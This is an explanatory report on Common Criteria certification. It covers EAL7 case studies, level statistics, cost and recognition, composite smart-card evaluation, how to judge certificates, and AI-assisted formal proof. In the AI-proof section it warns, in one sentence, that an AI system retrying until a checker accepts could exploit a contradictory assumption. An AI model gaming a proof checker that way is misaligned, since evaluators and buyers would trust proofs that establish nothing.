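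Thales assigns 4 security objectives to the interpreter and 13 to its environment. It leaves 7 of the 14 threats in the security target entirely to the environment, including the loading of altered applets and the execution of data as if it were code.

The most important assumption in the security target is that somebody verifies each applet before it goes onto the card. A normal Java compiler doesn't let a programmer turn a number into a reference to an object, but someone could edit the compiled file to do this and so reach an address that belongs to another applet. A program called a bytecode verifier detects such files. As Thales explains, the applet is verified before loading because most smart cards have too little memory and processing power to make all the checks while it runs. A digital signature can then show that nobody has changed the file since it was verified. The proof doesn't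 apply if an attacker manages to load an unverified applet.

The security target's guarantee of correct execution also holds only "in absence of perturbations". An attacker can use a laser or disturb the power supply to make a chip skip an instruction, possibly the one that compares the contexts. Protection against this comes from the chip's sensors and other countermeasures, and from the laboratory's attack tests.

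#### What a buyer can check

Thales lists the formal model among its internal documents, so a buyer can see which requirements the model covers but cannot read it or rerun the proof. The laboratory, CEA-LETI in Grenoble, could do both. ANSSI reports that the laboratory used its own methods, which the agency had approved, for components on which the international methodology gives no guidance.

The security target is inconsistent because Thales adapted it from the one for the whole platform and left in some of the old wording. One page describes the target of evaluation as the entire open platform, and the next describes it as the virtual machine. A later passage includes the mechanism for loading patches in the target. That passage alone would suggest that the EAL7 evaluation covered software updates, but ANSSI's description rules this out.

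Thales also writes that the formal evidence shows the firewall "has been implemented correctly with respect to the specification". EAL7 does not require proof of this, since the required proofs end at the high-level design.

sec-certs' *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine Version 5.1 (ANSSI-CC-2023/45)* records a maintenance update in April 2024, five months after certification. The new certificate, issued in February 2026, covers two hardware revisions, each in two configurations. It still uses the 2017 text of Common Criteria version 3.1, so even the newest level 7 certificate doesn't show how hard EAL7 will be to reach under the 2022 edition.

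### How smart card vendors arrived at this boundary

In 2008, Boutheina Chetali and Quang-Huy Nguyen, researchers at Gemalto, which Thales bought in 2019, described a commercial Java Card product for which the company had produced all the formal evidence that EAL7 requires. They modelled the security functions in Coq and linked the models by refinement. The product was certified at a lower level because its other assurance components did not reach EAL7, so the level alone did not show that the formal work had been done.

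ANSSI (2013) certified the virtual machine of Gemalto's ID Motion identity card at EAL7 as a separate target of evaluation. The vendor's announcement on Business Wire says the virtual machine keeps the hosted applications apart. The target was small enough for Gemalto to meet every EAL7 requirement, including those for testing and the life cycle.

The virtual machine of Multos M3 followed a few months later. Multos is another system for running several applications on one card. According to sec-certs' *Virtual Machine of Multos M3 G230M mask with AMD 113v4*, its certificate lasted from July 2013 until September 2019. Trusted Labs, a French company that specialises in security evaluation, was among the developers of both products, so two certificates in one year don't necessarily show that EAL7 was spreading through the industry.

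All the EAL7 smart card certificates in the table come from France, and all but the one for Multos belong to Gemalto or its successor. Fewer organisations have therefore learned to do this work than there are certificates.

### ProvenCore

ProvenCore is an operating system for protected parts of a device, such as the area of a phone's processor that handles keys and payments. If its certificate covers what the vendor describes, it is the broadest software to have reached EAL7. It manages processes and offers developers a Unix-like interface, so it does much more than a bytecode interpreter.

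Stéphane Lescuyer of ProvenRun described the design in 2015. Its central property is isolation, meaning that one process can read or change another's resources only through permitted communication. The company writes its models and code in its own language, Smart, and proves a chain of refinements from an abstract model down to a detailed one. The method resembles seL4's, but ProvenRun developed its own proof tool. Evaluators would have less outside experience to draw on in justifying trust in that tool than with Coq or Isabelle.

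In its announcement, ProvenRun claims that ProvenCore was the first operating system or trusted execution environment with a proof "down to the generated code". The proofs of the seL4 microkernel already extended to machine code in 2013, so the claim is true only if a microkernel doesn't count as an operating system. The company also says it proved the entire trusted computing base, which is every part that security depends on. An EAL7 certificate does not by itself confirm either claim.

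ProvenRun has since sought a lower level, EAL5+. The company reports on its certification page that ProvenCore completed an EAL5+ evaluation on another type of processor, RISC-V, in 2022, and that the company did not ask ANSSI for a certificate. It is also seeking EAL5+ for its current products, in one case with AVA_VAN.5. ProvenRun still uses the formal proofs in developing and selling the system, so a vendor can evidently keep using them without paying for another EAL7 evaluation.

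### INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6+

INTEGRITY-178B, from the American company Green Hills Software, is a separation kernel for aircraft and military systems. A separation kernel divides one processor into partitions and lets information pass between them only where the configuration allows it. The United States certified INTEGRITY-178B at EAL6+ in September 2008. The target of evaluation included a particular computer board with a PowerPC processor.

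The requirements came from a US government protection profile for separation kernels, which was intended for systems facing highly capable attackers. The formal work used the theorem prover ACL2 and a property named GWV after David Greve, Matthew Wilding and Mark Vanfleet. In simplified form, GWV concerns one area of memory, a. Take two states of the system, s and t, in which:

- the same partition is running
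- the contents of a are the same
- every area that the running partition can read, and from which information may flow to a, has the same contents.

After one step from each state, a must again have the same contents in both. Everything else in memory may differ between s and t, so nothing else can have influenced a. GWV can be checked one step at a time, whereas noninterference compares whole runs.

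The developers modelled the kernel at several levels of detail. The lowest model followed the C code closely, and reviewers compared the two by hand. This tied the model to the code more closely than a mapping from modules to source files would, although the product's level was below EAL7. Specialists from the National Security Agency also tried to break into the system.

In 2011 the United States withdrew the protection profile on the grounds that a conforming kernel did not by itself give enough confidence in the system built around it. Someone could configure a correct separation kernel to let secrets flow to the wrong partition, or put a badly written program in charge of a permitted channel.

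A 2010 count found that no software product had reached EAL6 or above, but the INTEGRITY-178B kernel had done so in 2008. Whoever made the count may have classed the kernel as a system of hardware and software, but Java Card platforms also run on a certified chip and are usually regarded as software products. The count was out of date by 2013 in any case, when the two virtual machines reached EAL7. The portal's 2024 list also includes several versions of NXP's JCOP, a complete Java Card platform, at EAL6+.

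### Mondex at ITSEC E6

Mondex was an electronic purse, a smart card that stored money and could transfer it directly to another card without contacting a bank. In 1999 it reached E6, the highest level of the older European criteria. E6 is the closest equivalent to EAL7, and ANSSI's report lists both as the upper limits of European recognition for smart cards.

The bank had two main concerns. Nobody should be able to create money, and if a payment failed, the missing amount had to be traceable. Susan Stepney, David Cooper and Jim Woodcock wrote a model in Z in which a payment of v from purse A to purse B happens in a single step. It can end in two ways:

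- The payment succeeds. A's balance falls by v and B's balance rises by v.
- The payment is lost. A's balance falls by v, and A's record of lost money rises by v.

Let T be the sum of all balances and L the sum of all recorded losses. A successful payment changes neither. A lost payment of amount v lowers T by v and raises L by v. T therefore never rises, so payments create no money. T + L stays constant, so every missing amount is recorded.

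Real cards need several steps to make a payment. The receiving card, B, requests the amount. The paying card, A, deducts it and sends it, and B adds it to its balance and sends an acknowledgement. If someone pulls a card out of the reader after A has deducted the money but before B has received it, neither balance includes it. Each card then logs the interrupted payment, and the amount counts as lost once both cards have logged it.

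The difficult part was proving that this protocol refines the single-step model. In the one-way device, the function α could turn each detailed state into an abstract one immediately. But while money is travelling between two purses, whether the abstract payment will succeed or be lost depends on later events. The team therefore used a more general refinement rule, which let them reason backwards from the outcome.

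They wrote the proofs by hand, and the work uncovered a flaw in a secondary protocol, which the developers changed. In 2006 several research groups repeated the proofs with software tools as an exercise. One group, using the prover KIV, found small errors in the handwritten arguments, but the main result still held. The model excluded the possibility of forged messages between purses, so the security of the money depended on cryptography that the proofs did not cover.

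### How focused a level 7 product has to be

The standard's description of EAL7 as suited to products with "tightly focused security functionality" fits these cases if it is applied to the claim rather than the product. A diode is simple throughout. The MultiApp card has an installer, cryptographic functions and a dozen applications, but its EAL7 claim concerns one loop and its firewall. ProvenCore fits least well because a whole operating system has many functions, although its central property is a single rule about isolation.

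Every product that reached EAL7 is designed to keep networks, applets or processes apart. Separation rules are well suited to proof because they stay the same whatever the separated parts do. The proof about the interpreter does not require a model of the passport applet, and a data diode works the same way for every file. Mondex enforced a different kind of rule, but that rule could also be stated without describing what people were buying.

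These products are also components, so the customer's security also depends on the proxy software, applets or processes that others supply. Thales has the interpreter, the platform and the chip certified separately, which shows this dependence, but only to a buyer who reads all three certificates.

Vendors do not always seek EAL7 for products with a narrow function. The portal's June 2024 list includes 14 certificates for data diodes and similar one-way devices. Fox-IT and Arbit hold the only two at EAL7+. Ten others are at EAL4+, one at EAL2 and one at EAL1. One of the ten EAL4+ certificates is for Fox-IT's own diode, which Singapore certified in 2020.

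Seven of those ten EAL4+ certificates include AVA_VAN.5, which EAL7 also includes. But their vendors did not supply a formal model, although a diode would be among the easiest products to model.

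## How to choose a level, and why most products stop below 7

A vendor choosing a level can start by looking at what other vendors have chosen. The latest full breakdown, which Common Criteria published in July 2025, covers 1,794 active certificates. The row for each level includes its augmented versions.

| Level | Active certificates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No level | 473 | 26.4% |
| EAL1 | 21 | 1.2% |
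| EAL2 | 253 | 14.1% |
| EAL3 | 97 | 5.4% |
| EAL4 | 383 | 21.3% |
| EAL5 | 346 | 19.3% |
| EAL6 | 168 | 9.4% |
| EAL7 | 5 | 0.3% |
| Other labels | 48 | 2.7% |

Chips, smart cards and related products account for 708 of these certificates, or 39%. Office printers and copiers have 257, network equipment 237, operating systems 39 and databases 13.

The share of products certified at EAL2 to EAL4 shrank, according to jtsec's *CC Statistics 2024*, a count by a Spanish evaluation laboratory. The shares of EAL5 and EAL6 grew, as did the share with no level, which was 39% of the 382 products certified in 2024, compared with 32% for 2020 to 2024 as a whole. jtsec includes certificates that appear only on national websites, which may be why it lists a Dutch EAL7 certificate from 2024 that the portal's table lacks. Both jtsec's count and the portal's predate the end of Europe's national schemes. ICCC's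 *2026 CC Statistics Report* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, calls 2026 the first opportunity to assess the effect of the EUCC.

Price alone does not explain which level vendors choose, because if it did, each level would have fewer certificates than the one below. EAL4 and EAL5 each have more than three times as many as EAL3, and the number then falls from 168 at EAL6 to 5 at EAL7.

### Cost and time

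According to Patel, evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This range is not broken down by level, and vendors and laboratories rarely publish figures that are. The older figures are out of date. In the 1990s, some vendors reported spending 1 million to 2.5 million dollars on evaluations comparable to EAL4. In 2009, the seL4 team quoted an industry rule of thumb of 10,000 dollars per line of code for EAL6, which would have come to 87 million dollars for its kernel. Chip vendors can hardly be paying that rate today, given how many EAL6 certificates they obtain.

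Part 5 of the standard, published on the Common Criteria Portal, describes costs only in words. EAL2 should not require much more time or money than good commercial practice. For a developer who already works rigorously, the extra cost of EAL5 is probably "not large". EAL6 and EAL7 are for products that protect assets valuable enough to justify higher costs. These descriptions suggest that the steep increase in cost comes after EAL5, once formal modelling begins.

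The Common Criteria Portal's June 2024 product list includes NXP's NCJ38A0, a microcontroller for cars certified at EAL5+. NXP added eight of the ten components that separate EAL6 from EAL5, including the complete mapping of the source code and the highest resistance to attack. It left out the formal model and the strictest analysis of test coverage.

Some vendors stop at EAL5 even though they know how to do the formal work, so cost isn't the whole explanation. In May 2024 France certified one family of Samsung chips at EAL6+ and, six days later, three other families at EAL5+. Samsung could clearly produce a formal model, so it presumably saw too little demand for one in the other chips.

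### Adapting an existing product

EAL4 is the standard's practical limit for retrofitting an existing product. Up to that level, a vendor can produce most of the evidence by documenting and testing the product it already has. EAL5 also requires a well-structured internal design, so a vendor whose code lacks one has to rewrite the code.

Microsoft's SQL Server shows that retrofitting to EAL4 is realistic even for a very large product. Spain certified one build of SQL Server 2019 at EAL2+ in October 2020 and a later build at EAL4+ in April 2022. The vendor can also have a later build certified at a lower level. SQL Server 2022 received EAL4+ in September 2023, and a newer build received EAL2+ eight months later.

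The June 2024 list is consistent with a barrier above EAL4. The data diodes from Fox-IT and Arbit are the only products above EAL4+ in its categories for access control, boundary protection (which includes firewalls), data protection, databases and attack detection. However, the same pattern would appear if vendors could afford to go higher but no customers asked for it.

### Who recognises a higher level

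Under the CCRA, a certificate at EAL3 or above counts only as EAL2 in other member countries, unless the product conforms to a collaborative protection profile. An international technical community develops such a profile with the endorsement of the CCRA's management committee, and the profile can include assurance requirements from levels up to EAL4. The CCRA does not provide for recognition at EAL5, EAL6 or EAL7.

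The CCRA's limit on mutual recognition matters most to vendors who sell worldwide. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in March 2021, 14 of the CCRA's 31 members issued no certificates of their own and only accepted those of others. In these countries, a firewall vendor with an EAL4 certificate gets no more credit under the arrangement than a competitor with EAL2, unless a collaborative protection profile applies.

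European countries had a more generous agreement among themselves, SOG-IS. It recognised levels up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices, and up to EAL4 for most other products. The July 2025 figures show a large difference between the regions:

| Schemes | Certificates with a level | Above EAL2 |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, including Turkey | 1,117 | 979 (88%) |
| All others | 156 | 20 (13%) |

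Recognition is probably only one cause, since Europe also has several of the largest chip vendors and many laboratories with experience at high levels. But Samsung, a Korean company, has its chips certified in France, which suggests that vendors seek certification where high levels are recognized.

The EUCC has since replaced the European national schemes. atsec's *One Year of EUCC*, published in early 2026, reports that those schemes could issue no new certificates from the start of March. The EUCC has only two assurance levels of its own, which depend on the vulnerability analysis:

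| EUCC level | Vulnerability component | Usual evaluation assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | AVA_VAN.1 or 2 | EAL1 to EAL3 |
| High | AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 | EAL4 to EAL7 |

QIMA's *Common Criteria in 2026* gives the same range for "substantial" and warns that vendors waste resources by choosing "high" for a product that doesn't need it. An EAL4 database and an EAL7 data diode are both "high", so a buyer who wants to know whether the vendor supplied proofs must look for the components on the certificate. The European regulation therefore makes resistance to attack easier to sell than depth of evidence, and depth of evidence is all that EAL7 adds to EAL6.

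### What the United States asks for

A vendor selling to US national security agencies has little use for a high level. The United States has replaced the levels with exact conformance, so none of its 186 active certificates in July 2025 had a level. Canada had issued 102 certificates without a level, and Japan 97. Exact conformance also rules out augmentation, so a vendor that has proved its packet filter correct cannot add the proof to its claim.

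Vendors who want to sell to both kinds of buyer may need to pay for two certificates, which leaves less money for a higher level. Canada certified Fortinet's firewalls running FortiOS 6.2.7 at EAL4+ in October 2021, and certified the same version against protection profiles three months later.

#### The case for exact conformance

Under exact conformance, vendors cannot draw the evaluation boundary wherever is convenient. Two firewall vendors that use the same profile must claim the same mandatory functions, so a buyer can compare their products.

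The profiles also come with specific tests, so two laboratories should do much the same work. In a typical test described by Patel, a security target lists 12 combinations of encryption algorithms for secure connections. The evaluator offers them to the product one at a time and finds that it accepts only nine. Such a test requires little judgement and detects a difference between the claim and the product. Sun and colleagues add that a vendor can use the published tests to assess its own product before the evaluation. Laboratories can also automate the tests, as jtsec's sister company Lightship has done.

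#### The case against it

The weakness of evaluation against a profile is a lack of depth. In August 2024 Japan certified an office printer against a 2015 profile for hardcopy devices. sec-certs lists 14 assurance components for the printer, of which 13 are those of EAL1 and the other requires the vendor to state the threats. The vendor therefore did not have to supply design documents or source code, and the laboratory only had to survey publicly known vulnerabilities before attacking the product. The profile's own tests are more specific than anything in EAL1, so calling this EAL1 would be slightly unfair. But those tests mostly check that functions work as described, so they can miss the undescribed behaviour that a determined attacker looks for.

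A level is hard to interpret when vendors choose their own claims. If two products have the same necessary security features, a higher level is grounds for more confidence in the product that has it. Sun and colleagues go further and say that product is more secure, but the extra evidence may reveal nothing. Exact conformance gives products the same features, so a grade for depth of evaluation would mean more than it did before, but the United States no longer issues one.

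A profile can also fail to fit a new kind of product. Patel mentions profiles written for a self-contained appliance, which a software agent running on someone else's computer cannot satisfy no matter how its vendor words the security target.

The American choice is reasonable for routers and operating systems, which change often and tend to fail in familiar ways. It is much less suited to products that guard valuable secrets against skilled attackers, because a common checklist gives little assurance against attacks its writers did not foresee.

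### Complexity and updates

EAL6 and EAL7 require a simple design. For an operating system with hundreds of interfaces, the vendor would have to remove most of them or restrict the claim to a small part of the system. The EAL7 certificates for virtual machines on smart cards show that restricting the claim is possible, but buyers of an operating system usually want assurance about the whole system.

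Frequent releases are a separate problem. According to sec-certs, the United States certified Apple's macOS 13 in February 2024, more than four months after Apple released macOS 14, and the certificate expired two years later. Most US certificates last about two years, compared with five for most others. Patel notes that even a new build during the evaluation can make weeks of recorded test results useless.

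Each change to a product takes more work at a higher level. Suppose the vendor of the one-way device wants to change how it replies to oversized frames. At EAL2, this might mean revising the interface description and repeating some tests. At EAL7, the vendor must also revise the formal model, both versions of the specification, the design, the proofs that connect them and the mapping to the source code. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) defines a major change under the EUCC as one that may adversely affect assurance. A vendor that ships security fixes every month cannot put each one through a deep evaluation.

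### Why smart-card chips are the exception

Smart-card chips commonly reach EAL5+ and EAL6+. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued all 166 EAL6+ certificates active in July 2025, nearly all of them for chips and smart-card platforms. The reasons other vendors stop at lower levels apply less to chips.

An attacker can buy a payment card and spend months attacking it in a laboratory with microscopes and lasers. The protection profile for chips therefore requires EAL4 plus AVA_VAN.5 and strict security at the development site. A vendor that has prepared a product for this kind of attack has already done some of the work for EAL6.

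Chips also change slowly, because a manufacturer cannot revise the circuits in cards already in use. A certificate can stay relevant for years, although many chips can load new code. The same few companies also get chips certified often, so they can reuse their documents, models and staff from one chip to the next. In 2024 NXP had 37 products certified, Samsung 27, STMicroelectronics 24 and Infineon 23. That year 80 products followed the standard profile for chips, more than followed any other profile.

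SOG-IS also helped by recognizing the highest levels for this type of product. As a result, EAL5+ and EAL6+ are normal in this market, and a vendor with only EAL4+ might look weak.

Almost none of these vendors continue to EAL7. EAL6 already includes AVA_VAN.5 and a formal model, and both levels count as "high" under the EUCC. The additional evidence at EAL7 is of little direct use to a bank that wants to know whether thieves can extract keys from a card.

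### Certifying a small core and building on it

Chip vendors can also spread the cost of an evaluation over every product that uses the chip. The standard offers several ways to build on a certified component, and they carry over different amounts of assurance.

The simplest approach is to treat the component as part of the operational environment. The vendor of a payment application could state in its security target that the card has a certified chip, and the laboratory would assume the chip works. According to the standard, this gives no formal assurance about how the two parts interact.

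Composed assurance packages cover the interaction between components that have each been evaluated separately. They come in three grades, CAP-A to CAP-C. The laboratory tests the interface between the components and looks for vulnerabilities that arise from combining them. But because the evaluators see limited information about the design, these packages can demonstrate resistance only to attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential, the same as EAL4, so two EAL7 components combined in this way would not make an EAL7 system.

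Smart cards use a third method, composite evaluation, for which the 2022 edition has a package named COMP. The laboratory that evaluated the chip prepares a special report for the laboratory that will evaluate the software. The second laboratory then:

- checks that the two security targets are consistent (ASE_COMP.1)
- checks that the software follows the chip's user guidance and the findings in the special report (ADV_COMP.1)
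- checks that the vendor has put the right parts together and delivers them securely (ALC_COMP.1)
- tests the finished product (ATE_COMP.1)
- attacks the finished product (AVA_COMP.1)

Checking the guidance matters because a chip may depend on its software for protection. For example, the guidance might tell programmers to make a critical comparison twice, so that an attacker cannot skip it by disturbing the chip once. If they ignore this, the product may be vulnerable even though the chip's certificate is valid.

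A Korean passport is an example of this method. France certified Samsung's S3D384E chip at EAL6+ in April 2024. In September 2025 Korea certified passport software from KOMSCO on that chip, and sec-certs records that the evaluation relied on the French certificate. The combined product received EAL5+ in one configuration and EAL4+ in another, both lower than the chip's EAL6+. The two configurations follow different protection profiles, and the EAL4+ configuration supports an older way of controlling access to the passport data.

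### What cheaper proof changes

Until recently, anyone planning formal work had to find people who could write the proofs. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the seL4 kernel took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. At an assumed 150,000 dollars per person-year, the labour would cost 3 million dollars, several times Patel's figure for a whole evaluation. The seL4 team reported that about nine of the 20 person-years had gone into tools and methods that others could reuse, and expected a similar kernel to take about six person-years. The project also proved much more about the code than EAL7 requires.

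Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would make such proofs much cheaper. A language model may write invalid proofs, but a proof checker rejects them all, so the model can keep trying until one passes. Less than a year later, the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, used Anthropic's model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026).

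| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Software | One kernel | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Main statement proved | The code does only what a detailed specification permits | The program ends normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion |
| Limits | Hardware and some low-level code assumed correct | Inputs under 64 MB; modelled RISC-V processor and Linux |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
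| Who wrote it | Specialists, over 20 person-years | Claude |

#### What Claude proved

The project began with existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement that no input under 64 MB causes a crash, and Claude then had to prove that statement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the limits in the table. The size limit matters little in practice, since few programs receive larger inputs from an attacker and no fuzz test could try even a tiny fraction of the inputs below the limit.

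By using the fuzz tests, the researchers avoided writing a specification for each library, which is normally a large part of the work. But the proofs rule out only crashes and similar errors, and only in the functions that the tests call. A function that returns a wrong answer without crashing still satisfies the proven statement.

Trying to prove these statements also exposed mistakes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format agrees with the published specification. This proof is closer to the seL4 proof because it covers correct results as well as the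 absence of crashes.

#### Which certification costs remain

Claude's main proofs would not be enough to get the one-way device an EAL7 certificate. They concern compiled code, for which EAL7 requires no proof, and they do not cover the security objectives. A device that leaks secrets through the reply "full" but never crashes would still pass. The vendor would still need to prove noninterference for the model and refinement for the specification and the design.

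But the same ability should make those proofs easy to write. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. The proofs for a small one-way device are far shorter, so writing them is probably no longer a serious obstacle.

The vendor must still decide what to prove. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts a proof could exploit a contradictory assumption, as older automatic provers have done. Evaluators can rerun the checker instead of reading 600,000 lines of proof, but they have to understand the theorem, the model and every assumption.

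Most of the other work at EAL7 does not involve proof. AI may also reduce the cost of writing the module descriptions, the code mapping and other documents, but the laboratory must still inspect the development site, examine the hardware and attack the product, and the certification body must review the result.

Cheaper proof could help most with updates. A vendor could repair its proofs automatically for each release and learn immediately if a change breaks a security property. The new release would still need the certification body's approval before the vendor could call it certified. More vendors will probably use formal methods as the cost falls, but the number of EAL7 certificates may grow slowly unless buyers start asking for them.

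### Three choices

A vendor starts with the buyer's rules, because a deep evaluation is wasted if the buyer requires a particular profile instead. If those rules leave a choice, the vendor selects the AVA_VAN component based on the most difficult attack the product must resist. The vendor can then decide how much other evidence is worth producing.

#### An office printer

A ministry worries that one employee might read another's documents, or that somebody might recover old pages from a discarded printer. Most people who would try this have ordinary skills and little equipment, so AVA_VAN.1 or 2 is usually enough.

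Printer certification has become shallower. sec-certs lists software for Canon copiers at EAL3 in 2006. In November 2024 Japan certified a printer at EAL2 with ALC_FLR.2 under an older US profile, while the newer profile for hardcopy devices sets no level. A vendor selling to US agencies should choose exact conformance to whichever printer profile the US scheme currently accepts. For other buyers, EAL2 with ALC_FLR.2 is sensible because the CCRA recognises both. In the European Union this corresponds to "substantial". EAL4 would cost more and, without a suitable collaborative profile, would be recognised abroad only as EAL2.

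#### A payment chip

Suppose a team of several experts (8 points) with restricted design information (3) and specialised equipment (4) could extract a key within two months (7) from a card it bought (0). This attack scores 22 points on the general table for attack potential, which is High. Evaluators use a special table for smart cards, but the conclusion is likely to be similar. The chip must withstand such an attack, so it needs AVA_VAN.5.

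The standard profile for chips already requires this, so the choice is between EAL4+, EAL5+ and EAL6+. EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 and ALC_DVS.2 is common and adds a well-structured design. EAL6+ also requires the formal model. It is worth considering if the chip has a code loader or memory protection that many later products will depend on, because European rules let the vendor limit the model to such functions. TrustCB's *EUCC Certificates* (2025) lists an NXP smart-card platform only as "high", a rating that any of the three levels would earn, so the vendor should ask its customers whether they also check the EAL.

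#### A one-way network device

A defence agency using a one-way device has to expect highly skilled attackers, so AVA_VAN.5 is again appropriate. How much formal evidence to add depends on the design.

For a data diode with a single optical fibre and no return channel, EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 is usually better value than EAL7. A formal model would mostly confirm what is obvious from the design, and it would not reveal a hidden path in the hardware.

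The invented device needs more assurance, because ordinary tests may miss a leak through the receipts it sends to the low side. Its vendor could claim EAL4 augmented with AVA_VAN.5, ADV_SPM.1, ADV_FSP.6 and ADV_TDS.6. This package includes the formal model, the formal specification and the refinement proof for the design, but leaves out requirements such as the measurable life-cycle model and the repetition of every test.

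Full EAL7 makes sense if a particular buyer requires it or will pay for it, or if the device is so small that the remaining work is modest. Under the CCRA, other countries would still treat it as EAL2.

The proxy software on both sides of either device changes more often, so the vendor can certify it separately at a lower level and update it without affecting the device's certificate. If the agency wants assurance about the complete gateway, the vendor can add a composed evaluation at CAP-C, which covers the interface between the parts but only against attackers with Enhanced-Basic attack potential. The one-way rule can still hold if an attacker takes over the software on one side, provided the device enforces the rule without relying on either side.

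## How to judge a certificate after it is issued

A buyer can check most of what matters about a certificate in two public documents, the certification report and the security target. The checks below are ordered to save work, since a failure at an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

1. Exact version: does the certificate name the version and options in use?
2. Boundary: does the target of evaluation include the functions the buyer relies on?
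3. Delegated functions: which security functions does the vendor leave to other products?
4. Assumptions: are they true where the product will run?
5. Vulnerability component: how strong an attacker did the laboratory consider?
6. Date: how old is the evaluation, and has the certificate expired?
7. Later patches: which updates has the certification body accepted since then?

### The exact version

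A chip can have several certificates, so it is easy to pick the wrong one for a product. The YubiKey 5 is a small USB device for signing in to online accounts. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) identifies its chip as Infineon's M7893 B11, with version 1.03.006 of Infineon's elliptic-curve library, the software that creates digital signatures. Germany's BSI has certified this chip several times at EAL6 augmented with ALC_FLR.1, but not always with the same software. BSI (2018) names versions 1.03.006 and 2.03.008 of the library, BSI (2020) names only 2.03.008, and BSI (2022) names no elliptic-curve library.

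Someone who looked up the chip at the end of 2022 would have found a new EAL6+ certificate that did not cover the YubiKey's signature software. The 2018 certificate covered that software until April 2023.

A certificate may also cover only some of a product's options. The chip's RSA library accepts keys from 512 to 4,096 bits, but the 2018 certificate covers only keys of 1,976 to 2,048 bits and keys of 4,096 bits. It covers RSA key generation in the newer version of the library but not in version 1.03.006.

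A product can be the certified version but not be set up in the certified configuration. Patel reports that evaluators who follow a vendor's setup guide sometimes get so lost that they have to reset the device to its factory state. Some devices lose a required setting when they restart. The instructions for the certified configuration are often in a separate supplement, and an administrator can run the product for years without knowing that the supplement exists. A buyer should ask for it, and ask whether the vendor has a tool that checks the configuration automatically, as some do.

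### The boundary, delegated functions and assumptions

The buyer can compare the boundary in the security target with a list of the functions it needs, such as remote login or automatic updates. The buyer needs other evidence for any function missing from the functional requirements.

Vendors sometimes move the boundary during the evaluation. Patel found one security target whose revision history shows a larger boundary after comments from the certifier, and another whose vendor removed requirements in one revision and added components in a later one. The revision history is therefore worth reading, because a requirement removed during the evaluation may be one the product could not meet.

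Delegating a function to another product is often reasonable. For the 2018 chip, BSI lists three objectives for the environment. Software developers must use the chip as its guidance requires, they must treat users' data properly, and manufacturers must protect the chip while they build it into a card. A chip vendor can't do any of this for its customers, but a bank that buys finished cards needs to know whether it was done. The best evidence is a composite evaluation of the whole card.

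A certificate's assumptions can exclude the most likely attack from the evaluation. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a network camera that Norway certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to its local network. The laboratory therefore probably never tested the camera's network interface. The assumption may hold in a sealed control room, but not in an office where visitors can plug in a laptop. The buyer should ask whether each assumption is true where the product will be used, and whether an attacker could make it false.

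### The vulnerability component

The next entry to find is the AVA_VAN component, which is on the front page of a certificate under the EUCC. For a newer Infineon chip, BSI (2026) lists the EUCC level "high", the component AVA_VAN.5 and the package EAL6 together.

A certificate based on a US protection profile usually has a much lower component, which requires only a search for publicly known vulnerabilities and tests that assume an attacker with basic attack potential. Patel warns that buyers who hear "penetration testing" tend to imagine skilled attackers spending weeks on the product.

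The search also depends on knowing the names of a device's components, so the evaluators won't look up an old encryption library if the vendor has not disclosed it. A buyer can ask the vendor for a list of third-party components and search for vulnerabilities in each one.

### Whether higher levels go with fewer vulnerabilities

Janovsky and colleagues tested this by comparing the documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the Common Criteria portal with the US National Vulnerability Database. Some of the researchers had helped discover ROCA and Minerva, two of the flaws described below.

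That database links each vulnerability to records of the affected products. The researchers' program matched a certificate to a product record if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed and the names were similar enough. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and found that 89% were correct.

The program found at least one vulnerability for 362 certificates, about 7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because only 684 certificates matched any product record. About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified, and 41% before. Laboratories didn't necessarily ignore the earlier ones, because a vendor may have patched the product without changing the version number in its name.

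The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to compare assurance with vulnerabilities. It runs from −1 (products with more assurance always have fewer or milder vulnerabilities) through 0 (no relationship) to 1. They counted only vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid.

| Measure of assurance | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
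|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Configuration management (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.14 (not significant) |

Products at higher assurance levels had about as many known vulnerabilities as products at lower levels, but those vulnerabilities tended to be less severe. The correlation between level and severity was −0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in ranks, so Janovsky and colleagues' description of the relationship as strong seems overstated.

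Even this may not be an effect of certification. Configuration management correlates with severity as closely as vulnerability analysis does, although it mostly concerns how the vendor tracks versions. Perhaps careful vendors both choose higher levels and write better software. Simpler products also reach a high level more easily, and researchers look harder for flaws in popular products. The correlations do not adjust for any of this. They also include flaws in parts of a product that the laboratory never examined.

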